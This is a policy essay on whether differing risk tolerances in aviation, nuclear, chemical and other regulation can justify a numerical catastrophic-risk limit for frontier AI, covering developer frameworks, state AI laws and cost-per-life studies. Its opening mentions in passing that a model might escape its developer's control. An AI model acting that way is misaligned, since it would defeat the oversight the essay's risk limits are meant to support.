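# Whether inconsistent risk regulation leaves any defensible basis for an AI risk limit

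## Risk tolerances and the missing figure for AI

A risk tolerance, or acceptance criterion, is a limit on how much risk someone may accept, usually stated as the probability of a given harm over a given period. Regulators of aircraft, ships and nuclear plants use such limits to decide whether a design may go ahead or needs more protection. Since about 2023, governments, companies and researchers have been asking what the equivalent should be for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They are concerned with catastrophic harms, such as those from a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control.

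The obvious way to set a numerical risk limit for AI is to borrow one from an industry that already has one. Critics reply that regulators tolerate very different levels of risk from different hazards, that many of these differences come from statutes, court rulings and politics, and that no existing tolerance can therefore justify a limit for AI. Much of this dispute depends on the difference between limits that regulators have written down and limits that outsiders infer from regulators' decisions.

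### A depot on the edge of town

In safety regulation, risk usually means the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) take this definition from international standards in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

A hypothetical depot stores chlorine beside a town of 10,000 people, all equally exposed. Small leaks kill one resident every ten years on average. The main tank also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of bursting, which would kill 1,000 people.

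| | Small leaks | Tank burst |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a fatal event | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deaths per event | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Yearly risk to each resident | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills one particular exposed person. Here it is 1 in 50,000, and leaks and bursts contribute equally to it. Societal risk is the chance that one event kills a given number of people. Here the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people is 1 in 10,000, all of it from bursts. The AI catastrophes at issue are like tank bursts, in that a single event kills many people.

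An absolute limit is a level of risk that an operator may not exceed, whatever it costs to stay below it. Suppose the regulator sets two. The individual limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance of death a year for any resident, and the societal limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of an event that kills 1,000 people. The depot exceeds the individual limit by a factor of two and the societal limit by a factor of ten.

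A regulator could weigh costs instead. For that it needs the value of a statistical life: the money a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If each resident would pay $100 a year to cut their own risk by 1 in 100,000, the town as a whole would pay $1 million a year to prevent 0.1 deaths, which puts the value at $10 million. (Nobody is pricing a named person here. The figure only sums up what people will pay for slightly better odds.) The regulator then compares it with the cost per life saved, which is the cost of a measure divided by the number of deaths it should prevent:

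- Detectors that put an end to the fatal leaks cost $200,000 a year and prevent 0.1 deaths a year, or $2 million per life saved.
- A second wall around the tank costs $4.5 million a year and cuts the chance of a deadly burst from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. That prevents 0.09 deaths a year, at $50 million per life saved.

On these numbers, a regulator that weighs costs against benefits would require the detectors but not the wall. The detectors alone also reduce each resident's risk to 1 in 100,000, just inside the individual limit, but meeting the societal limit still requires the wall. So even when everyone agrees on the facts about the depot, whether the town gets the wall depends on the kind of rule the regulator chose.

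### Written limits and implied ones

Now suppose the regulator ordered the detectors and left the tank alone, but never wrote down a limit. An outsider can still work out its implied tolerance, which is the level of risk a rule accepts in practice, from what the rule requires and what it leaves alone. One measure is the risk that remains, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a thousand deaths. Another is the most the regulator would spend to save a life, which lies somewhere between the $2 million it would spend and the $50 million it would not.

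That is a wide gap, but a bigger problem is that both readings assume a choice the regulator may never have made. Its statute may cover leaks but not tanks, a court may have struck down an order to build the wall, or nobody may have proposed one. The calculation gives the same result whatever the reason for the missing wall, yet only a regulator that considered the wall and rejected it has judged the remaining risk acceptable. An anchor is an existing figure or principle offered as the reason for setting a new limit at a particular level. An implied tolerance is a poor anchor if nobody decided that the risk was acceptable.

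### What AI developers use in place of a tolerance

Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it when it makes a generation's worth of improvement possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

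Governments have accepted this approach. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recount in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that 16 companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. The companies could define those thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or deployment context, and they mainly chose capabilities.

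Koessler and colleagues argue that decision-makers ultimately care about risk, but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision, while evaluators can test capabilities more easily. They therefore recommend that a company first state how much risk is too much. The company would then model how a capability could lead to harm, and use the models to find the capability level at which risk would exceed that limit and the safeguards that would bring it back down. Day to day, it would monitor capabilities. The depot's operator is in a similar position. The operator can't see whether a tank has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting, but can read a pressure gauge. A pressure limit is a good rule as long as an engineer derived it from some view of how many bursts are too many.

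Developers have left out this starting point, the risk tolerance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) shows why a company has a tolerance even if it never states one. Given a model of how harm comes about, the tolerance, the capability threshold and the minimum strength of the safeguards depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. A developer that has chosen its threshold and safeguards has therefore also chosen a tolerance, whether or not anyone at the company has calculated it. Outsiders could calculate the tolerance for the depot, but they mostly cannot do so for an AI company because they do not know how much risk its safeguards leave.

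The fullest check of what companies have written down is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), which scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. On defining a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, while every other company scored below 10%. No company expressed a tolerance as severity times probability.

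Several companies stated only part of a risk tolerance. xAI named more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Neither company said what probability of such an event it would accept. Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but didn't define "heightened" or "severe".

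The percentages deserve some caution because the assessors belonged to SaferAI, which produced the framework by Campos and colleagues, and they based their criteria on that framework. A low mark therefore partly measures distance from SaferAI's own proposal. But the absence of a probability does not depend on how the 65 criteria are weighted. Developers may have revised their documents since, but the general practice had not changed by April 2026, when *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still described capability thresholds as the usual substitute for a limit on risk.

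Ziosi and colleagues note that many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds relative to a baseline, which may be a competitor's model. Stelling and colleagues found clauses of this kind at both OpenAI and Anthropic. A depot owner who need only match the depot next door never has to name a limit, and the risk at both depots can rise together. Ziosi and colleagues also note that developers accept or reject risks one domain at a time, and that their criteria for total risk are missing or unstated. If leaks and bursts at the depot each expose a resident to a risk of exactly 1 in 100,000, each meets a limit of 1 in 100,000, but their combined risk exceeds it.

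### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to regulating the acceptance of risk itself. Its AI Act places binding duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to comply. Under the Code's safety chapter (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page), providers must describe and justify how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the main risks, they define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They may add estimates of risk, and they must leave a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that fail. If a provider finds the risk unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess again. If it goes ahead, it must give the EU's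 AI Office its reasons and the conditions under which they would no longer hold.

The Code's measures on risk acceptance contain no figure. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that providers themselves decide what level of risk is acceptable. They must decide in advance, so they cannot loosen the standard when a launch is near. Even the Code's example of a quantitative risk estimate, which Ziosi and colleagues quote, uses placeholders, pairing a probability of "X-Y%" with damage of "X-Y EUR".

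California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, contains more numbers. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) entry, the act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition gives numerical thresholds for severity, but its only indication of probability is the word "material", which is not in the act's list of definitions.

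Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The section on frameworks would not prevent a developer from publishing one that tolerates a 1% yearly chance of such an incident, as long as the developer followed it.

New York and Illinois have followed the same model. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended act requires large developers to publish how they handle "catastrophic risk" thresholds. The bill on the New York State Senate site begins its definition of that term with California's words, "a foreseeable and material risk".

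Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act's definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states. California's act contains no probability limit, so the Illinois act and the third state's probably don't either. Both take effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois adds annual compliance audits by independent third parties, which Latham & Watkins describe as a first in US law. An auditor can establish whether a developer kept to its framework, but cannot judge whether the framework tolerates too much risk until somebody sets a limit.

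A pending New York bill of May 2026, listed in LegiList's *S 10456* (2026), would give that job to a state office, which would set minimum standards for these frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The bill was in committee that month, and it would still take a number or a method to define "unreasonable".

### Why people look to other industries

Koessler and colleagues list regulators in the nuclear, maritime, aviation and space industries that mandate or recommend numerical risk limits. For example, an American aviation rule says that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Such a figure is attractive to someone who wants a limit on AI because a public authority set it, unlike AI developers' own thresholds, and because it predates frontier AI, so nobody chose it to let a particular model through.

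Campos and colleagues argue that, in principle, regulators should set the tolerance for AI through a democratically legitimate process. Until that happens, developers should set and publish their own, and should justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis. This makes existing figures the default and requires developers to explain why they would accept more risk. Almost all the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on this point.

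With AI, regulators also have less time to learn. Aviation and nuclear power improved their safety practices gradually, largely by studying accidents. Stelling and colleagues point out that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would remove that feedback. A regulator cannot wait to see how many such disasters the public will tolerate, and a limit from an industry with a history of accidents looks like a substitute for that experience.

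A borrowed figure can substitute for the missing AI figure only if the reasons behind it also apply to AI. Koessler and colleagues note that limits differ between industries and between jurisdictions, and that the ethical view behind a criterion is rarely explicit. Anyone who borrows a figure therefore has to justify choosing it over others, often without a record of why the original regulator chose it.

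## The argument that inconsistent regulation leaves no anchor

The case against borrowing an AI limit from another industry has four premises:

1. Tolerances differ between hazards by orders of magnitude.
2. The differences come from statutes, litigation and politics, and no morally relevant feature of the hazards explains them.
3. A figure with that origin gives no reason to adopt it elsewhere.
4. Anyone who borrows a limit for AI needs such a reason.

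Someone who accepts all four might draw any of three conclusions, which differ a great deal in strength.

The mildest conclusion is that no single precedent settles what the AI risk limit should be. It requires only premises 1 and 4, that tolerances differ widely and that anyone who borrows one has to give a reason for choosing it. Even if every regulator had excellent reasons for its own limit, an AI regulator would still have several to choose from, and would have to show that frontier AI resembles, say, an airliner more than a chlorine tank.

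A stronger conclusion is that somebody must justify the AI limit without relying on precedent. This conclusion requires all four premises, and premise 2 must hold without exception. If even one existing limit rests on a good reason that also covers AI, a regulator can borrow both the limit and the reason. Evidence that many existing limits are political accidents means that a regulator who borrows one must show that it rests on such a reason, but it doesn't rule out borrowing.

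The argument's strongest conclusion is that no limit on AI risk is defensible. This doesn't follow from the four premises without a fifth, that only an existing risk tolerance can justify a new one. If that were true, the first regulator to limit a risk would have had no justification, and no later regulator could have had one either. The conclusion also counts against having no limit, because a government that sets none still tolerates whatever risk developers take, with no better justification.

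### How far written limits differ

Written limits are better evidence for premise 1 than implied tolerances, because somebody chose them. Koessler and colleagues quote limits for American airliners and British nuclear plants. Section 450.101 of the US Federal Aviation Administration's regulations limits the danger from rocket launches. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a benchmark for cancer-causing air pollutants in its 1989 rule on benzene, and the American Society of Civil Engineers publishes reliability targets for buildings in its standard ASCE 7-22.

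| Hazard | Limit or target | Harm counted |
|---|---|---|
| US airliners | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | Any one failure condition that would prevent safe flight and landing |
| UK nuclear plants | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million | Death of a member of the public |
| US rocket launches | 1 in 1 million per launch for any one person, and 0.0001 expected casualties per launch in total | Death or serious injury |
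| US industrial air carcinogens | About 1 in 10,000 per lifetime | Cancer in the most exposed person |
| US ordinary buildings | About 3 in 100,000 per year | Structural failure that is neither sudden nor widespread |

The probabilities range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 billion, a factor of 100,000. That range overstates the disagreement because the probabilities cover different periods, such as an hour of flight or a lifetime of living near a factory, and different outcomes, such as a beam failing or a person dying.

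Limits on individual risk are fairly similar when expressed in the same unit. The British nuclear figures range from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 a year. EPA's lifetime benchmark, spread over 70 years, comes to about 1.4 in 1 million a year. Someone who lives near a launch pad with ten launches a year faces a risk of at most 1 in 100,000 a year. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the field of risk analysis, proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of 1 in 10,000 a year, his estimate of the risk people normally accept in daily life. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) quotes this recommendation. Regulators and engineers working on different hazards, under different laws, therefore arrived at figures within the same range. Someone who favors borrowing these limits for AI can argue that they show roughly what people will tolerate,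 and that an AI regulator should start there.

This is a good objection to premise 1, but it helps less with AI than it first appears. The top of the band is still a hundred times the bottom, and not all regulators arrived there independently. As described below, American nuclear regulators matched one of their limits to the risks in other industries. Agreement is weaker evidence when regulators have looked at each other's figures.

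The bigger problem is that these limits apply to individual risk, while the AI catastrophes at issue kill many people at once. Suppose a country of 330 million people shares a risk evenly. A limit of 1 in 1 million a year per person allows 330 expected deaths a year, or an event that kills 1,000 people about once every three years. The lax end of the band, 1 in 10,000, allows 33 such events a year. No AI regulator would accept either. The band is more sensible for an event that kills everyone, because each person's risk then equals the chance of the event. But even then, the limit on the risk of human extinction is no stricter than the limit on the risk of death for one person living beside a reactor.

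The risk tolerances implied by regulators' decisions show no comparable cluster. In the 1990s, Tammy Tengs and colleagues found that American life-saving measures ranged from those that saved money to those costing more than $10 billion per year of life saved. Premise 1 is therefore well supported for what regulators do in practice, but less so for the limits on individual risk that they write down.

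### The tests in American law

American statutes require agencies to apply quite different tests, and much of the variation in US tolerances starts there.

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set national air standards at the level "requisite" to protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". In 2001 the Supreme Court held, in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations*, that the agency may not consider cost when setting them. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* explains why science can't settle what level meets this test. The evidence on fine particles (PM2.5, or soot) points to harm at every concentration, so somebody has to decide how much margin is adequate. In 2024 EPA lowered the annual limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre, after its administrator gave most weight to the concentrations at which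 the evidence of harm was strongest.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". The Supreme Court ruled in a 1981 case about cotton dust that "feasible" means capable of being done, which rules out weighing costs against benefits. If two substances are equally deadly but one is harder to control, workers may lawfully face more risk from that one.

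Before OSHA can apply that test, though, it must find that the risk is "significant". This requirement comes from the lead opinion in the 1980 Benzene ruling, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, in which the Court set aside OSHA's reduction of the benzene limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Justice Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling gasoline vapours. He also warned against treating the requirement as a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA nevertheless adopted his example of 1 in 1,000, measured over a working life, as its benchmark for workplace standards.

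The Delaney Clause of 1958 bars any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose, and Congress passed a matching clause for colourings in 1960. The Food and Drug Administration later tried to approve a dye, Orange No. 17, whose lifetime cancer risk it estimated at no more than 1 in 19 billion. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the colourings clause allowed no exception for trivial risks. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the 1958 clause and required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm instead, so the legal limit for a residue could change that year even if its toxicity had not.

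The phrase "unreasonable risk", which appears in several statutes, has no single meaning either. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, EPA had to weigh costs and choose the least burdensome remedy, and in 1991 a court threw out most of the agency's asbestos ban for failing to do so properly. In 2016 Congress kept the phrase but forbade EPA to consider costs when judging whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable. The pesticide statute still includes economic costs in its definition of "unreasonable". New York's pending AI bill would have the same ambiguity.

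Under these rules, a risk of 1 in 19 billion was too high for a dye, while a workplace risk begins to count at roughly 1 in 1,000. The two figures differ by a factor of 19 million, and nobody at either agency chose that gap. Workers know more about their risks than shoppers do, and they get paid, which may justify some difference, but it is hard to believe that it justifies one this large.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

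Politics can also change a tolerance while the statute stays the same, and American regulators have recently provided two examples.

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which aims to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050. The order directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider two foundations of radiation protection. One is the linear no-threshold model, under which any dose raises cancer risk in proportion to its size. The other is the requirement to keep exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the legal dose limits.

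The NRC's proposal, released in July 2026, would replace ALARA with set actions for licensees that become stricter as doses approach the limit. It would keep the linear model, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. The NRC argued that ALARA invites subjective judgement, excessive caution and inconsistent enforcement. It expected the whole proposal to save the industry about $9.5 million a year. It cited global competition in energy-hungry technologies such as artificial intelligence as one reason for urgency.

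In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the NRC had confirmed the science behind the linear model while dropping the principle based on it. This supports premise 2, because the push for change came from energy policy while the NRC's basic model of the harm stayed the same. The NRC has real reasons, but they mostly concern how easy a rule is to apply and predict, not how much radiation risk is acceptable.

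However, the 2026 proposal largely keeps the NRC's dose limits, even though it removes ALARA. In *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, McDermott (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the standards for exposure of workers and the public "are not changing". That slightly oversimplifies the proposal, which would let some workers exceed annual limits if they stay within limits over several years, and would allow case-by-case variances from the public limits. Still, someone who had borrowed an NRC dose limit in 2024 would have found nearly the same limit in the proposal.

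The Energy Department, which has its own radiation rules, had already dropped ALARA. Speakers at a meeting covered by AIP expected the NRC to issue final rules in November 2026. The first major reactor rule that the NRC completed under the order, in October, concerned licensing rather than radiation. It lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

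For decades, EPA estimated how many lives a rule would save by reducing fine particles and ozone, and multiplied that number by the value of a statistical life. In January 2026, EPA (2026) announced in its economic analysis of a gas turbine rule that it would no longer put a monetary value on the benefits of reducing either pollutant, though it would still count emissions. The agency argued that its earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision, especially as the air became cleaner and the effects of the remaining pollution less certain.

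Resources for the Future, a research institute whose economists work on such valuations, replied that EPA had published ranges and confidence intervals for years, and that successive expert panels had endorsed its methods. It also pointed out that the turbine analysis gives costs in dollars, with only a few lines on their uncertainty. This last point is hard to answer, because leaving out the benefits for being uncertain would justify leaving out the costs too.

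In 2024, EPA said the new soot limit would bring up to $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. Under the 2026 practice, an analysis of the same limit would include the cost but no monetary benefit from reducing soot, even though soot is just as deadly. Administrations of both parties had already used different values for a life, according to Newsday, but leaving the value out is a much bigger change than adjusting it.

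In September 2026 EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for power plants, which had also reduced soot and ozone. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) estimates that the lost health benefits are worth more than double the savings EPA expects. That estimate depends on the institute's modelling and on giving deaths a monetary value, so an agency that leaves out that value can reach the opposite conclusion about the same emissions.

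The soot limit itself has held so far. Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule* reports that the D.C. Circuit rejected challenges from states and business groups, along with the administration's request to strike the limit down. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026) reports that business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court in August to review a D.C. Circuit decision upholding an EPA air rule, apparently this one. In both the nuclear and air-pollution cases, a new administration quickly changed how regulators treat risk below or apart from the written limit, but the limit was harder to change. An outsider who inferred a risk tolerance from the agencies' decisions would get different answers in 2024 and 2026.

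### Limits that came with reasons

So far the evidence favours premise 2, but some regulators did explain their figures.

When the NRC revised its standards in 1991, for example, it set the worker limit so that a worker's risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer roughly equalled the risk of death in industries without radiation. It borrowed from other industries because it held that nuclear workers should not face more danger than other workers do.

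The one-in-a-billion figure for aircraft also has a derivation, set out in European guidance that uses the same figure. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours, and new designs should do no worse. The guidance then "arbitrarily" assumes that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divides the total among them, which gives each a limit of one per billion flight hours. Most of this is sound engineering, and no court or legislature had to supply the number. But the derivation depends on an accident record, which frontier AI does not have.

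Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, found that government agencies in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries commonly decide what risk is acceptable by weighing a technology's benefits against its potential harm. If that is right, some limits differ for a good reason, because the benefits differ. But this doesn't much help a regulator who wants to borrow a limit for AI. A limit justified by the benefits of air travel doesn't account for the benefits of a frontier model, and the more closely a limit fits its own hazard, the harder it may be to apply to another. The regulator needs a reason that covers both hazards, as the NRC had when it compared workers with workers. An AI regulator could try the same kind of comparison, but catastrophic AI risk falls on whole populations, so it would have to explain which other risk to the public is the right one to match, and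 why.

### Whether a political origin disqualifies a figure

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, reject the suspicion of politics behind premise 3. They argue that American safety thresholds came largely from "broad democratic deliberations" among elected representatives, regulators and experts, and that AI companies are now replacing them with their own tolerances. To some extent, they and the critics of borrowing are describing the same events. Congress's vote for zero cancer risk in food additives, for example, was both political and a democratic decision about acceptable risk.

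A political origin doesn't make a figure wrong. If the mayor of the depot's town had picked the limit for chlorine by tossing a coin, it might still be the right limit. The point of premise 3 is only that the toss gives the next town no reason to copy it. A vote is better than a coin toss because people have reason to respect what their legislature decides, but only on the question the legislature answered. A food manufacturer has to obey Congress's decision about what may go into food, but that decision set no limit on the probability of an AI-assisted epidemic.

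Some AI systems raise the same risk question as technologies that are already regulated. Khlaaf and Myers West focus mainly on AI inside weapons and critical infrastructure, and argue that these systems must meet the thresholds that already apply there. This is clearly right for an AI system that helps fly an airliner. Passengers face the same crash whether software or a hydraulic pump fails, and the aviation limit already covers the aircraft, so there is no need to borrow a limit from another field. But the aviation limit does not cover a general-purpose model whose worst outcome is that a stranger obtains a weapon.

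Whatever its origin, an older risk limit was not chosen to suit an AI developer. A regulator could provisionally adopt one for that reason, without thinking it better than the others. But agreeing on a limit would be harder than agreeing which side of the road to drive on, where there are only two options and drivers don't care which is chosen, because AI developers could argue over many existing limits and would have good reason to prefer the loosest.

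## Equal cost per life as the test of rational regulation

Regulatory reformers, mostly economists and policy analysts, see inconsistent risk regulation as a fault that regulators could fix. They want agencies to spend about as much to save a life from one hazard as from another. If that standard is sound, it might also justify an AI risk limit in a way that borrowing limits from other hazards does not.

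### Why moving money saves lives

Suppose the town with the chlorine depot is about to pay for the second wall, which costs $4.5 million a year and prevents 0.09 deaths, while 22 other towns have identical depots without detectors. Detectors for all 22 towns would cost $4.4 million and prevent 2.2 deaths a year. Anyone who prefers the wall has to justify about two more deaths a year to the residents of those towns.

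Moving money from one programme to another saves lives whenever the second saves more lives per dollar. The gain shrinks as the cheapest opportunities run out, and disappears only when the last dollar spent in every programme saves the same number of lives. Reformers therefore treat equal marginal cost per life as the test of rational regulation. People can apply the test without putting a value on a life, as long as they agree that saving more people is better than saving fewer, so it should appeal even to those who dislike cost-benefit analysis.

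Tammy Tengs, who led the best-known research on this question, compared two programmes in a 1997 report for the NCPA, a think tank. American controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life a decade, or $5.4 million per year of life saved. Screening black newborns for sickle cell anaemia cost $236 per year of life saved, but a fifth of them were not screened. Tengs calculated that moving $45,000 from the phosphorus controls to screening would pay for the missing tests and save 192 more years of life annually. At $5.4 million per year of life, the people protected by the phosphorus controls would lose about three days of life in total.

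### 587 interventions and 60,200 lives

For *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), Tengs and colleagues collected published economic analyses of 587 American measures, from vaccinations to aircraft safety. The original analysts had used different methods, so Tengs and colleagues revised the estimates to fit common definitions where they could. They defined cost as the net resources a measure used and effectiveness as the years of life it saved, with future years discounted at 5% a year.

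The median measure cost $42,000 per life-year saved. The median was $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for injury reduction and $2.8 million for the control of toxins. At the median, a year of life saved by controlling toxins cost about 150 times as much as one saved by medicine.

Tengs and her doctoral supervisor, John Graham, then asked what the country was losing through this pattern. For *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), they took the 185 measures with national data and consulted experts on how widely each was used. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, recounts the two results that made the study famous. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would save 60,200 more lives a year. Alternatively, the country could save the same number of lives for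 $31.1 billion less.

The second figure exceeds the total cost of the 185 measures, which Tengs put at $21.4 billion a year, because some measures save more money than they cost. For example, advising pregnant women to stop smoking saves more in medical treatment than it costs in doctors' time.

Tengs also repeated the analysis for government regulations alone in the NCPA report. The 139 regulations in the data cost $4.11 billion a year and saved 94,000 life-years, and the best use of that money would have saved 211,000. Graham called the country's failure to save the extra 60,000 people "statistical murder". In 2001 he took charge of the White House office that reviews federal regulations.

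### Spending that never happened

Lisa Heinzerling, a Georgetown law professor who had opposed Graham's nomination, went back to the sources behind the two studies. Ninety of the 185 measures were toxin controls that EPA would be responsible for, and EPA had put only 11 of them into effect. Yet Tengs told the Senate that the study had assumed zero implementation for only 20 of the 185. The study therefore counted at least 59 unissued rules as at least partly in force. Tengs and Graham treated even EPA's overturned asbestos ban as fully in force. Moving money away from a rule that is not in force saves no lives, because the money was never being spent.

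The same problem affects the range of costs that people quote from the 1995 study. Its most expensive measure, at $99 billion per life-year, was a control on chloroform from paper mills that EPA had never proposed. Nine of the ten most expensive measures were toxin controls, and no agency had implemented any of the nine. An agency that declines to spend $99 billion to save a year of life is doing what the reformers ask, so its refusal is not evidence of inconsistency.

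Heinzerling could not work out how much this inflated the 60,200 figure, because Tengs and Graham never gave her their assumptions for each measure. The published totals give a rough bound. If the 90 EPA measures were all among the 139 regulations, the imaginary spending was at most $4.11 billion of the $21.4 billion, or about a fifth, so most of the money in the overall exercise was real. The exercise on regulations alone is much less reliable, since imaginary spending could make up a large part of its $4.11 billion.

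Heinzerling also found that some measures were listed several times, once for each analyst's estimate. Arsenic control at glass plants had one entry at $2.3 million per life-year and another at $51 million. Emission controls at phosphorus plants, the expensive measure in Tengs's own example, appeared five times. If Tengs and Graham moved money from one arsenic entry to the other, they saved no one, because both entries were estimates for the same measure.

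These duplicates also help show how far the estimates can err. Two analysts' estimates for the same arsenic control differed by a factor of 22, and two estimates for a ban on one kind of home insulation differed by a factor of 20. A twentyfold gap between two different rules may therefore reflect only a difference between analysts.

### Missing benefits and discounted years

Tengs and colleagues counted only years of life saved, which leaves out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems. Their count also tends to leave out non-cancer deaths from toxins, because analysts can rarely quantify them. Tengs and Graham acknowledged that their method missed some benefits, but they didn't adjust for them.

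Discounting shrinks the remaining benefits, most of all for toxin controls, because cancer usually appears long after exposure. At 5% a year, the last of 42 years saved for a 35-year-old counts as an eighth of a year. Heinzerling points out that at this rate, a billion deaths 500 years from now count for less than one death today.

The choice of discount rate makes a large difference. *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* (Graham, 2008) calculates that 1,000 lives saved in 30 years are equivalent to 57 lives today at 10%, the official American rate as recently as 1990, 131 at 7%, and 412 at 3%. At 5% they would be equivalent to about 231, so removing 30 years of discounting would cut a measure's cost per life-year by a factor of a little over four. If every toxin control had such a delay, the median would fall from $2.8 million to about $650,000, which is still 34 times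 the median for medicine, so discounting accounts for only part of the gap.

### What Tengs and Graham replied

Tengs told the Senate that, according to experts the study consulted, a toxin control might be partly in use even if EPA had never required it. Some companies do act before the law requires it, but Heinzerling doubts that many would voluntarily adopt controls that cost millions of dollars per life-year and mostly benefit other people. Her argument is stronger, because Tengs neither named the experts nor offered evidence that companies had paid for such controls voluntarily.

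Six years after Heinzerling's article, Graham replied that a study of reallocation has to include measures not yet in use, because if every measure were already in full use, there would be nowhere better to send the money. This is correct, and it justifies including cheap measures that nobody has adopted, since they can receive money. But it doesn't answer Heinzerling's objection, which was that the study also took money from expensive measures that nobody had adopted, even though nothing was being spent on them.

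Tengs defended discounting with an argument known as the Keeler-Cretin paradox. Suppose money earns interest, but a life saved later counts for as much as a life saved now. A regulator could then save more people by investing this year's safety budget and spending it next year. The same reasoning applies next year, so the money is never spent. Discounting lives at the same rate as money removes this reason to wait. Heinzerling answers that the cost of saving a life may rise, and that nobody can later prevent today's pollution. Both points are fair, but they show only that waiting can be a mistake, not that the right discount rate is zero.

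Graham accepts that there is no scientific basis for assuming that unmeasured benefits and unmeasured costs cancel out, but he denies that analysts consistently understate how many lives a rule will save. In 1984 the Department of Transportation predicted that airbags would save 9,000 lives a year, and the actual figure was about a third of that.

Tengs also protested that the two papers were "simply not focussed on the EPA" and did not assess the output of the regulatory system. The results support her first point, since over half of the potential gain lay in medicine and less than 2% would come from reallocating resources within EPA. But her own NCPA report did assess regulations, and in it she concluded that they saved fewer lives than they could because investment was haphazard.

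### Whether the money would move

Even with perfect data, the reallocation argument works only if money can be moved from one hazard to another. *Concerns About John Graham* (2002), from an advocacy group, objects that the country has no fixed budget for reducing risk, so spending on one hazard does not reduce the money available for another. If EPA drops its rule on phosphorus plants, the companies keep the money and none of it goes to testing newborns.

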